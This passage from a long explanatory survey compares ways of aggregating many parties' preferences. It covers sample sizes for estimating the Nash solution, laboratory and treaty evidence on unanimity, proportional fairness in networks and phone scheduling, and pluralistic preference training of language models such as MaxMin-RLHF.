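A constant c reduces the smaller group's share steadily, to 0.1 − 0.8c. A floor has no effect until it reaches about 0.039, and then the share drops to zero. Above that point, the penalty in the calculation for leaving the smaller group with nothing is less than the larger group's gain. For a group with 0.1 per cent of the residents, a constant of about 0.001 or a floor of about 0.0004 is enough to remove all its airtime.

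Noise therefore favours groups with small gains, while these remedies work against them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. As the constant grows, the outcome approaches the utilitarian one, because all the power means then rank outcomes by their average, as Cousins shows. A fixed constant also breaks scale invariance, since 0.05 is large for a party that can gain at most 0.1 and negligible for one that can gain 10. The arbitrator could set the constant in proportion to each party's greatest possible gain, but would then have to estimate those gains too.

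Cousins also uses a constant that shrinks to zero, so the geometric mean is defined when someone's gain is zero. This avoids the distortion but does not reduce noise.

### Which welfare functions can be learned

Cousins treats groups as the parties and uses the average utility of each group's members. As the samples grow, the welfare calculated from them approaches the true welfare, but it can do so extremely slowly for the Nash solution.

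In one example, group 1 always gains 1, while each member of group 2 gains 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the groups have equal weight, the geometric mean of their average gains is √p. Suppose everyone sampled from group 2 gains 0. Then p may be 0, or it may be slightly above 4ε², in which case the geometric mean is above 2ε. No single estimate is within ε of both possibilities. To keep the probability of this failure below δ, the arbitrator needs about

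ln(1/δ) / (4ε²)

people from group 2. With ε and δ both 0.05, that is about 300, whereas the same argument requires only about 30 people to estimate the group's average gain.

If group 2 has weight w, the geometric mean is p^w and the required sample becomes

ln(1/δ) / (2ε)^(1/w).

With a weight of 0.1, this is about 30 billion people. No sample size is enough for every possible weight.

*Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) extends the analysis to the whole family of rules indexed by α, the aversion to inequality. The next table applies the bounds to groups whose gains lie between 0 and 1, with the smallest group having a weight of 0.1. It shows how accurately the arbitrator must know each group's average gain to guarantee that the estimated welfare is within 0.05 of the true value.

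| α | Rule | Largest error allowed in a group's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | | 0.0006 |
| 1 | Nash | 0.0000000000001 |
| 2 | | 0.005 |
| No limit | Maximin | 0.05 |

The sample size needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the permitted error, so the rule at α = 2 needs about a hundred times as many people as maximin. Leaving out a single group can change the outcome that maximin selects, but once every group is in the sample, maximin is among the easiest rules to estimate. If each group's average is accurate to within 0.05, so is the lowest average. With ten groups, sampling about 1,200 people from each is enough to reach this accuracy for one outcome with 95 per cent probability.

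The Nash solution is hard to estimate because the geometric mean changes steeply when a group's gain is close to zero. In a simulation, Cousins gave a majority group an average utility of 0.999 and a minority group 0.001. The estimates varied most for rules close to Nash. They also varied more as the minority's utility approached zero or its weight became very small.

The Nash outcome avoids this region if lotteries are available and every group has something substantial to gain. The test of proportional changes implies that a group with weight w gets at least a fraction w of its greatest possible gain. The same is true of the Nash outcome calculated from a sample, if gains are measured by their estimates. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, each could gain 1 from some outcome, and the arbitrator knows every average to within 0.005. The calculated outcome then has a geometric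 mean within about 2 per cent of the highest possible. But errors have to be small relative to what each group can gain, so a group that can gain at most 0.001 needs answers a thousand times as accurate.

This doesn't protect a group that the sample misses. When the town overlooks its 1,000 opponents and runs the plant at full capacity, the geometric mean of all residents' gains falls from 0.992 to 0, even though nobody's gain changes by more than 0.001. Adding one imaginary opponent to the sample would restore the plant's level to 0.999 and the geometric mean to 0.992, but someone would have to anticipate that kind of opposition.

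The required sample sizes are for the worst case, and the arbitrator may not know in advance how difficult a problem is. Cousins therefore suggests starting with a small sample and repeatedly enlarging it, for example by doubling it, until the estimated error is small enough. The calculation has to allow for the extra chances of stopping too early, but this adds little to the total sample size.

### Learning utilities from comparisons

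People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score either one. Developers who train language models on these comparisons often fit a single measure of quality to everyone's choices.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows how pooling people's choices can hide a compromise. In one example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of options is tied in the pooled data. If the developer records which half each comparison came from, it can estimate each half's utilities separately, and the Nash and egalitarian rules then both select B.

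The method assumes that a party chooses the option it prefers more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. If the difference is 1, the party chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, 88 per cent. The developer estimates each party's utilities from how often it chooses each option, and works out which other utilities are plausible given the data. The developer then calculates the lowest welfare each possible policy could have under any of the plausible utilities, and selects the policy with the highest such minimum. This prevents the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

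With n parties and at least m comparisons from each, the loss of welfare is at most proportional to

C × √[(r² + d r² log d / n + log(n/δ)) / m],

except with probability δ. Here d is the number of features that describe an answer, and r is the smaller number of combinations of those features that the parties' preferences depend on. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy for the party with the least suitable data. The bound is the same for the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules, where egalitarian means maximin.

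More parties can make the task easier, because they all help reveal which combinations of features matter. Zhong and colleagues ran simulations with d = 24 and r = 3. For these values and δ = 0.05, the expression in round brackets is 83 with ten parties, 20 with a thousand and 26 with a million. If C stays the same, each party in a group of a thousand therefore needs to supply about a quarter as many comparisons as each party in a group of ten. But m must still be much larger than d. Language models can have thousands of features, so the parties would usually have to be groups rather than individuals.

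The simulations had 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. The method lost less Nash welfare than estimating each party separately. Pooling everyone's comparisons caused a large loss no matter how much data there was.

The Nash bound avoids the exponential sample sizes in Cousins's results because Zhong and colleagues add a constant that keeps every utility well above zero. This constant takes the place of the disagreement point in bargaining. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so the data cannot determine the constant, and its value can change the outcome. If B were worth 0.4 to each half of the population instead of 0.5, the Nash rule would still select B with a constant below 0.8, but would select A or C with a larger one.

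With many parties, a small loss of Nash welfare also doesn't rule out a large loss for one of them, because even doubling one party's utility barely changes the geometric mean. Zhong and colleagues' bound on how much one party could still gain without harming any other is therefore n times as large as their bound on the welfare loss. Keeping the bound on one party's gain constant as n grows would require each party to supply a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n².

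Other researchers have extended several parts of the paper since its first version in March 2024. According to Zhong and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace fixed parties with preferences that vary by context, and Xiong and Singh (2025) make the policy easier to compute. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) show that the method can reward dishonest answers, while the original bounds assume that answers are honest.

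### When comparisons show only the direction

Without the assumption about how reliably people choose, we can learn much less from comparisons between riskless outcomes. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. They prove that no procedure can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from this information.

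Suppose two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants it low and gains 1 − x², while party 2 wants it high and gains 1 − (1 − x)². The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select x = 1/2. If party 1 instead gains 1 − x⁴, it still prefers lower numbers, so the mediator receives the same information. But the Nash solution moves to 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.62.

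Asking parties to compare outcomes with lotteries would supply the missing information. If a party's utility is 0 for disagreement and 1 for its ideal outcome, its utility for any other outcome is the probability p at which it is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives its ideal outcome with probability p and disagreement otherwise. Each answer can halve the possible range of p, so ten accurate answers can locate it to within about 0.001. However, people would have to judge unfamiliar gambles consistently, which is difficult.

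Gupta and colleagues propose a different solution that uses only directions. At each step, the mediator adds up the parties' preferred directions, giving more weight to parties farther from their favourite outcome, and moves the proposal accordingly. In the example, the proposal settles at 1/2 in both versions.

The method does not use the disagreement point, so it ignores vetoes. In the town with one resident who refuses any level above 0.1, it would set the plant's level at 0.999999, because she counts the same as anyone else who prefers a level of 0. The proposal also depends on how the mediator describes the decision. If the parties negotiate over x² instead of x, it settles at x² = 1/2, or x = 0.71. The proposal therefore no longer depends on the shape of utilities, but it does depend on how distance between outcomes is measured.

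Gupta and colleagues simulated ten investors sharing a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, and estimated the directions from 1 to 10,000 comparisons per investor at each step. More comparisons brought the result closer to the one reached with exact directions, and portfolios with more stocks needed more comparisons. Even with few comparisons, the median result was closer to the exact one than the starting portfolio was. Few people would answer thousands of questions at every step, but software that predicts their preferences could.

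### Sampling opinions on open-ended questions

So far the arbitrator has known which outcomes are possible. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where a language model also writes the options. Participants describe their views in their own words. The model predicts how much each participant would agree with a new statement, and it writes statements that suit particular groups. The aim is a short list that represents the population. If the list has k statements, the procedure matches each one to an equal share of the participants. Whenever all members of a group containing at least 1/k of the participants would agree with some statement to at least a given degree, at least one member must be matched with a statement she agrees with at least that much.

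Generating a statement for everyone at once requires a prompt that contains all their views, which becomes too long in a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, any procedure needs either such long prompts or an exponential number of queries. Samples are enough if the possible patterns of agreement have limited complexity, as measured by the VC dimension. The guarantee then holds with high probability, and the length of each prompt does not depend on the number of participants.

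These proofs assume that the model answers perfectly. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), allows for errors. If the predictions of agreement are off by at most β and the generated statements fall short of the best ones by at most δ, the guaranteed level of agreement falls by at most 2β + δ, although groups may have to be larger for the guarantee to cover them.

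In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 US residents and produced five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said that it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". With five statements, the theoretical guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a fifth of the participants. Covering a group of 0.1 per cent would require 1,000 statements.

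## Unanimity in experiments and in treaty-making

A bargaining solution goes straight from the parties' utilities to an agreement, whereas real groups have to make proposals, vote on them and try again when a vote fails. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that requiring everyone to agree raises bargaining costs, because each member can hold out for a larger share. They expected these costs to grow with the size of the group, and fastest under unanimity. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) quotes Buchanan and Tullock's guess that bargaining costs "might approach infinity in groups of substantial size".

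### Groups of three and seven

Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested these predictions on students at Oxford, using a version of Baron and Ferejohn's voting model. Every member of a group proposed a division of a sum of money, everyone voted on all the proposals, and a computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again. Participants played 15 times with changing partners and received their earnings from one game. Their paper *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* used only groups of three, while *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014) compared groups of three and seven.

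| Group size | Participants | Sum to divide | Loss after each failed round | Proposals passed in the first round: majority | Proposals passed in the first round: unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | £20 | 10% | 87% | 70% |
| 3 | 45 | £20 | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| 7 | 56 | £50 | 50% | 75% | 67% |

Proposals failed more often under unanimity than under majority rule in every row, and under both rules they failed more often in groups of seven than in groups of three. When a failure halved the sum, first-round failures alone cost groups of seven an average of 16.5 per cent of the money under unanimity and 12.5 per cent under majority rule. Groups of three lost 13 and 6 per cent, respectively.

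The results did not support the prediction that group size matters most under unanimity. The gap between the two rules was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. However, the second experiment had only eight sessions. Once Miller and Vanberg allow for people in the same session behaving alike, the effect of unanimity itself is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

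Under unanimity, groups of seven passed more proposals than the acceptance rate in groups of three would predict. Members of groups of three accepted 84 per cent of other people's proposals. If members of groups of seven had accepted at the same rate, independently of one another, only 35 per cent of proposals would have passed, but 67 per cent did. Members of the larger groups accepted more often, 91 per cent of the time. Independent votes at that rate would still have passed only 57 per cent of proposals, so the refusals must have clustered on certain proposals.

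Proposers also asked for more in the larger groups. Under unanimity, they asked for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven. Yet members offered less than an equal share accepted 57 per cent of the time in groups of three and 75 per cent in groups of seven. One reason may be that the proposer's extra amount comes out of more people's shares. If a proposer takes 28 per cent more than an equal share, each of the others loses 14 per cent in a group of three but less than 5 per cent in a group of seven.

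Extending these figures to much larger groups is risky. If votes were independent, each member of a group of a hundred would have to accept 99.6 per cent of proposals for the group to pass 67 per cent. Members' acceptance rate rose between groups of three and groups of seven, but two group sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep rising fast enough.

### What a refusal gains

In the first experiment, the standard theory predicts that people will accept about 30 per cent of the sum, which is what they can expect from another round. Miller and Vanberg found that people refused 64 per cent of offers at this level under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Someone who refuses under majority rule may get nothing in the next proposal, because the proposer needs only one other vote, whereas under unanimity the next proposer still needs that person's vote.

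Refusing brought slightly better offers. In the 22 cases where someone's refusal blocked a proposal under unanimity, the average offer rose from 28 per cent of £20 to 32 per cent of £18. The person who refused gained 16 pence on average, while the group lost £2.

When the loss from each round of delay rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the passage rate for groups of three under unanimity rose only from 70 to 74 per cent.

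Other experiments found similar problems with unanimity. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, members could talk before anyone made a proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without one. Groups talked for longer under unanimity. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, also found fewer agreements under unanimity when members had private fallbacks and could refuse an offer to make their fallback seem better. By contrast, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed every majority-rule experiment on the Baron–Ferejohn model up to 2018 and found that most agreements came without delay.

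### When majorities settle too early

Delay is wasteful in these experiments because the money shrinks, but if the sum may grow, agreeing quickly can be a mistake. Suppose three people can divide £24 now or wait for £30. If they wait, one of them, chosen at random, will make a final offer and keep nearly everything, so each can expect about £10 from waiting. Under unanimity, a proposer would need £30 to satisfy all three now, so they wait. Under majority rule, a proposer can pay one other person £10, keep £14 and leave the third with nothing, and the group loses £6. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this kind of situation in the laboratory and found that unanimity was more efficient where theory predicted it would be.

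In other settings, majority rule does better. Glassmann and Sauermann (2012) found in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* that it can produce more welfare than unanimity when a group contributes to a public good.

In an experiment by Hoffer and Niederjohn, 17 groups of five each chose how many votes, from one to five, they would require to pick a point on a grid. Members started with $30 and lost more money the farther the point was from their own favourite. The group also paid a fee of 50 cents to $2 for each vote it collected. No group chose unanimity in any of the nine rounds, and average earnings fell as the number of required votes rose. The fee accounts for some of that fall, so the experiment is better evidence about which rules people prefer than about how much disagreement costs.

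### Paying for consent

Land assembly is a commercial version of the same problem. When a developer needs every plot on a site, each owner can hold out for a high price. Winn and McCarter (2017), in *Who's Holding Out?*, found that participants in a laboratory version lost 18.8 per cent of the possible gains on average. Much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little, rather than from sellers who held out. Giving buyers the power of compulsory purchase did not reduce the loss, which was then 19.4 per cent.

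Having more time to bargain can help parties reach agreement. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) found that people began more aggressively when they could bargain over several periods, but nearly all the exchanges eventually took place.

A newer idea is the "refund bonus", a payment to owners who agree to sell when too few others do and the deal falls through. An owner who expects the deal to fail then gains by agreeing, so general refusal is no longer a safe choice. In an experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), the bonus reduced the holdout problem. Someone has to commit to paying it, though, and a single holdout among thousands of owners could trigger payments to all the rest.

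### Treaties that countries can stay out of

Governments can also commit to a position before talks begin, for example by promising voters a minimum result. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) models parties that each announce the smallest share they will accept. Each announcement becomes binding with some probability. Incompatible binding demands rule out unanimous agreement, but a majority can leave out a party that asks for too much. An earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2020), concludes that unanimity does the most damage when there are many members and long gaps between sessions. It describes these predictions as broadly consistent with the record of the European Union, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN climate talks.

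Most environmental treaties do not need every country to join, however, so the main obstacle is free-riding rather than vetoes. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett predicted that a treaty without outside enforcement will have many members only if full cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway.

In a simple version of his model, each unit of pollution control benefits every country by one unit, as in Vohra and Ray's example, but providing z units now costs a country z²/2. Outsiders each provide one unit, while the members of a treaty with k countries each provide k. If one member leaves, the others stay together. With three members, nobody gains by leaving. A fourth country does better outside, because joining would raise total pollution control by six units but raise its own cost from 1/2 to 8. The treaty therefore stops at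 three members, however many countries there are.

| Countries | Members of the treaty | Share of the possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.12% |

Actual treaties have many more members than this, but many require little of them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country and lets each set its own emissions target. Even so, the United States left it for a second time in January 2026. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was more demanding because it set binding limits for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. This pattern fits Barrett's prediction, and it also means that the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much the members cooperate.

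The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main exception. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The gains are large, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Its members restrict trade in these chemicals with outsiders, and since the early 1990s a fund has paid developing countries' extra costs. Both measures change the choice each country faces in the simple model, which has no penalty for staying out and no payment for joining.

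### Consensus in trade and vetoes in Europe

The WTO has 166 members and normally decides by consensus, which its founding agreement defines as no member present formally objecting. Trade rounds seem to have slowed partly because more countries took part, though the agenda also grew from tariffs on goods to include services, patents and farm subsidies. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round in seven months. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took more than seven years, and the Doha Round, which began in 2001, never produced the full package its members had planned.

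Members secured the agreements that did pass by making concessions to objectors or avoiding objections. India blocked adoption of an agreement on customs procedures in July 2014 and gave way that November after winning assurances about its public food stocks. The same agreement lets developing countries set their own timetables for many of its obligations. An agreement on fishing subsidies took effect in September 2025, but only because negotiators had put off the hardest part, on subsidies that encourage too many boats to fish.

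The European Union passes most laws by qualified majority, meaning 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the population, but generally requires unanimity on foreign policy and taxation. Until December 2025, all 27 members had to agree every six months to renew the freeze on Russia's central-bank assets. That month, the Council switched to an emergency economic provision that needs only a qualified majority, and extended the freeze indefinitely over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia.

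The same month, the Union's leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. According to the European Council's conclusions, the loan would not affect the financial obligations of Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. This opt-out secured the deal, but one of the legal changes behind the loan still needed the approval of all 27 members, and in February 2026 Hungary held it up in a dispute over interrupted oil deliveries.

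These cases don't measure how much harder unanimity makes it to agree. Governments keep it for the subjects on which they least want to be outvoted, so those decisions would probably be harder under any rule. Even where a majority is enough, ministers usually look for wider agreement. An opt-out works for a loan, where three countries can be excused from paying, but not for a decision that has to apply to everyone.

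### Replacing the proposer with a formula

None of these groups used a bargaining solution to find its agreement. Miller and Vanberg attribute the extra failures in their larger groups to three things: more people have to agree, many people refuse less than an equal share, and proposers ask for more. If an arbitrator proposed the Nash outcome instead, the last two causes would disappear, because the players in their game are interchangeable and each would get an equal share. Larger groups would still need more people to agree.

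Outside the laboratory, the parties would also argue about the formula's inputs. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2015) assigned three players different payoffs to receive if talks broke down. As their theory predicted, players with a better fallback got more under unanimity, but could get less under majority rule because the others had reason to leave out a partner who would demand a larger share. The Nash solution also gives more to a party with a better fallback, so parties who can no longer bargain over shares still have a reason to argue over the disagreement point.

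A formula reduces bargaining the most if the parties accept it before they know what outcomes it will produce. They then need unanimity only once, to adopt the rule, instead of every time they apply it. The European Union extended qualified-majority voting in this way through the Treaty of Lisbon, which every member had to ratify. Irish voters rejected the treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after the other governments had promised that Ireland would keep its own commissioner and its control over taxation, military neutrality and abortion law.

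## Communication networks and language-model training

A formula can replace bargaining only if someone can compute it for everyone involved. Communication networks routinely compute one such formula, proportional fairness, which is the Nash solution applied to users' transmission rates. More recently, researchers have tried to use the same kinds of rules in training language models, where people disagree about what a good answer is.

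### Prices on a network

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed how a network can reach the proportionally fair outcome without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each link sets a price per unit of traffic that depends only on how much traffic it carries. Each user has a budget w and adjusts its rate x in response to q, the total price of the links on its route:

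change in x = k × (w − q × x),

where k sets the speed of adjustment. The rate rises by a steady amount and falls in proportion to its current level, so a high price slows fast senders most. TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable transmission, follows a similar pattern.

The rate stops changing when x = w/q, so every user spends exactly its budget. If prices settle where each busy link is just full, the result is the Nash solution when budgets are equal, and otherwise the weighted Nash solution with the budgets as weights.

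In the network with ten links, ten short-distance users and 90 long-distance users, suppose every user has a budget of 1 and the price on every link is 5. The short-distance users send 0.2 each, and the long-distance users, who pay on all ten links, send 0.02 each. The total on each link is twice its capacity, so the price rises. At a price of 10, the rates are 0.1 and 0.01, which fill the links exactly and are the Nash outcome. If another long-distance user joins, the price rises to 10.1 and everyone else's rate falls by about 1 per cent.

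The process doesn't require links to identify their users or users to know how many others there are. Kelly and colleagues proved that it is stable by finding a single objective that improves as the rates adjust. However, signals take time to travel, so users may respond to outdated prices. In *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, Kelly (2003) noted that earlier delay-based methods had difficulty combining fairness with stability, and described a family of algorithms that does better.

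Pricing also removes the advantage of registering twice, because splitting one budget across several connections buys the same total rate as before.

Users can also choose their own budgets. According to ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a guide to the literature, Kelly showed in 1997 that letting them do so can maximise their total utility when each user's utility rises with its rate, but by less and less. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1 and value a rate x at log x and 3 log x, measured in money. If they take the price as given, they pay 1 and 3 and receive a quarter and three quarters of the capacity, which is the utilitarian division. The network applies the weighted Nash solution, but users' willingness to pay determines the weights, so a richer user may get more.

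### Choosing which phone to serve

A mobile base station has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. It divides time into small slots and decides which phone to serve in each. A phone's possible rate changes from slot to slot as its signal fades and recovers. Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms*, analysed the scheduler that Qualcomm used in its High Data Rate system, which works as follows:

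1. For each phone, divide the rate it could receive in this slot by its average rate so far.
2. Serve the phone with the highest ratio.
3. Update all the averages, counting a rate of zero for every phone that was not served.

Serving a phone with possible rate R and average rate T raises the logarithm of its average roughly in proportion to R/T. By serving the phone with the highest R/T, the scheduler therefore always takes the step that most raises the sum of logarithms. It does not have to solve the whole problem at once, and the work in each slot grows only in proportion to the number of phones.

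Suppose a base station serves five nearby phones, which can each receive 10 units of data per slot, and five at the edge of its range, which can each receive 1. The table compares proportional fairness, maximising the total, and max-min fairness, first at these constant rates and then with each phone's rate varying independently around the same average. The varying rates follow an exponential distribution, a simple model of fading. All figures are calculated long-run averages.

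| Scheduler | Constant rates: near phone, far phone | Total | Varying rates: near phone, far phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | 2, 0 | 10 | 4.6, 0.002 | 22.8 |
| Proportional fair | 1, 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.9, 0.29 | 16.1 |
| Max-min | 0.18, 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.45, 0.45 | 4.5 |

With constant rates, proportional fairness gives every phone the same amount of time, while max-min fairness gives ten elevenths of the time to the far phones. Maximising the total gives the far phones almost no time, which Jorswieck, Sezgin and Zhang describe as unfair to users at the edge of the cell.

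Varying rates help all three schedulers because they can wait until a phone has a good signal. Proportional fairness benefits more as phones are added, because at least one is then more likely to be near its peak rate. New phones therefore increase the total rate, even though the base station's time is fixed. In the same model with 100 phones, half of them near the base station, the total rises from 16.1 to 28.5. Each phone still gets less, but its rate falls by a factor of about 5.6 instead of 10.

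The gain depends on how much the signals vary. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, pointed out that the gain is small when signals change slowly or have a narrow range, and proposed using several antennas to remedy this. Senst, Schulz-Rittich and colleagues, in *On the Throughput of Proportional Fair Scheduling with Opportunistic Beamforming*, proved that with many users this method approaches the rates that precisely aimed antennas would give if the users took turns. According to *Some Properties of the Proportional Fair Scheduling Policy* (2004), the gain is significant only when there are many users and their data can wait long enough for the signals to change.

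According to TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms*, 4G and 5G networks now usually use proportional fairness, with adjustments for traffic that needs a particular quality of service. Operators can also vary α, the aversion to inequality, to trade total capacity for equality.

### Why this works for many users

The network problem has a concave objective and a convex feasible set, so local improvements cannot get stuck at a poor outcome. According to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, a sender raises its rate more slowly as that rate grows, because extra capacity is then worth less to it. The network can also measure rates directly, and its designers have decided that utility depends on the rate alone, so nobody has to ask users how much a video call matters to them.

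The disagreement point causes no dispute either, because a user without a connection gets a rate of zero and any positive rate is better. No user therefore has a reason to block the allocation, and if one leaves anyway, the others can share the capacity. The operator also imposes the rule, so the users never have to agree on it. The success of proportional fairness in networks therefore shows that the Nash solution can be computed for many parties, but it gives little evidence about whether they would accept it.

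### What ordinary preference training averages

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually use everyone's comparisons of answers to fit a single reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, penalizing it for moving too far from the original model.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups have different preferences, the reward model that best fits the data reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. This averaging does not necessarily maximise average utility.

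Suppose 80 per cent of people value answer A by 1 more than answer B, while the other 20 per cent value B by 5 more than A. On average, B is better by 0.2. Under the usual assumption about how reliably people choose, members of the majority pick A 73 per cent of the time and members of the minority almost never do. Across all the choices, A is picked 59 per cent of the time, so it gets the higher reward. The greater strength of the minority's preference has little effect, because people who already choose B nearly every time can't choose it much more often.

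The next stage can turn this small lead into almost complete control. With a reward difference of 0.35 and a typical penalty strength of 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving A about 97 per cent of the time.

The weights also depend on who supplies the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. That rule results from the mix of people in the data and the way the reward model fits their answers, even if nobody chooses it deliberately.

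### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed maximin as an alternative. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model in rounds, each time improving the answers for the group with the currently lowest expected reward.

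They first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two artificial groups. The majority, which made up 80 per cent of the data, wanted positive film reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training on the pooled data produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Pooling thus missed a compromise, as in Zhong and colleagues' example, but the two preferences did not conflict much.

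A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the people, who formed two groups in each of three datasets. The training data included 60 people. After four rounds, the method had sorted everyone into the correct group. A single reward model did worse as the groups became less equal in size. In one dataset, its accuracy for the minority fell from 70 per cent with equal groups to 42 per cent when the majority was ten times as large, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

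The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, rated the trained model's answers above the original model's. In the last row, group A is ten times as large as group B.

| Training | Dataset 1: A, B | Dataset 2: A, B | Dataset 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
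| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Maximin raised the minority's result by 10 to 15 percentage points compared with the unequal single-reward training, and the majority did slightly better too, so the average rose. This is encouraging, but maximin is meant for cases where fairness and efficiency conflict. They did not conflict here, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the rule would lower the average when they do. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate could be as much as 7 points. The consistent pattern across three datasets is stronger evidence than any single gap.

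Maximin also needs a common zero for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't provide. Suppose one group values answers A and B at 1 and 0, and an equally large group values them at 0 and 1. Maximin gives each answer half the time. Adding 1 to all of the second group's rewards changes none of its choices, but the first group's reward then never exceeds the second's, so maximin always gives A. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the original model, but that means choosing the original model as the disagreement point.

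The developer also has to set the number of groups in advance. If the developer allows for two groups and the population has three, the method assigns the members of the third to whichever reward model fits them less badly. In a population of a million, many small groups could be merged into larger ones this way, and maximin would then not protect them.

### Later training methods

*MPO* (2025) connects maximin to the more common method of maximising a weighted sum of several rewards. Maximin is equivalent to maximising this sum when the weights are always those that make it smallest. *Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group its own standard for combining several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The developer then looks for a model that comes close to meeting every group's standard, or minimises a weighted sum of the squared distances from the separate standards. Squaring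 makes a large shortfall for one group count for more than small ones spread over several groups, but a small enough weight on that group can still offset this effect.

Nash learning from human feedback uses the Nash equilibrium of a game, not the Nash bargaining solution. Cai and colleagues explain that the players are two versions of the language model competing to produce the answer that people prefer. At the equilibrium of the basic game, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. If 60 per cent of people always prefer A and 40 per cent always prefer B, the equilibrium model always answers A. With only two possible answers, the method is majority rule and gives the minority no protection.

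Population-proportional training would make the model answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows how to work out which population shares are consistent with pooled comparisons, even when the data don't record each person's group. For example, if A beats B in 55 per cent of comparisons and beats C in 60 per cent, at most 55 per cent of people can have A as their favourite, provided they choose consistently. The method also has a setting that moves the model from proportional answers towards the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, if there is one.

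When there are only two answers and disagreement gives each group its worst outcome, proportional shares are also the Nash solution, as in the bargaining approach to moral uncertainty. The two rules differ when a good compromise exists. If everyone values a third answer at 0.9 of their favourite, the Nash solution always selects it, while a rule that only matches the shares of people's favourites never does.

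Another approach gives different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes the user's group into account. They measure its performance by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the model's average utility, in the worst case consistent with the data. With enough data, their method guarantees every group on a list drawn up in advance the best distortion bound possible for a whole population, even if the groups overlap.

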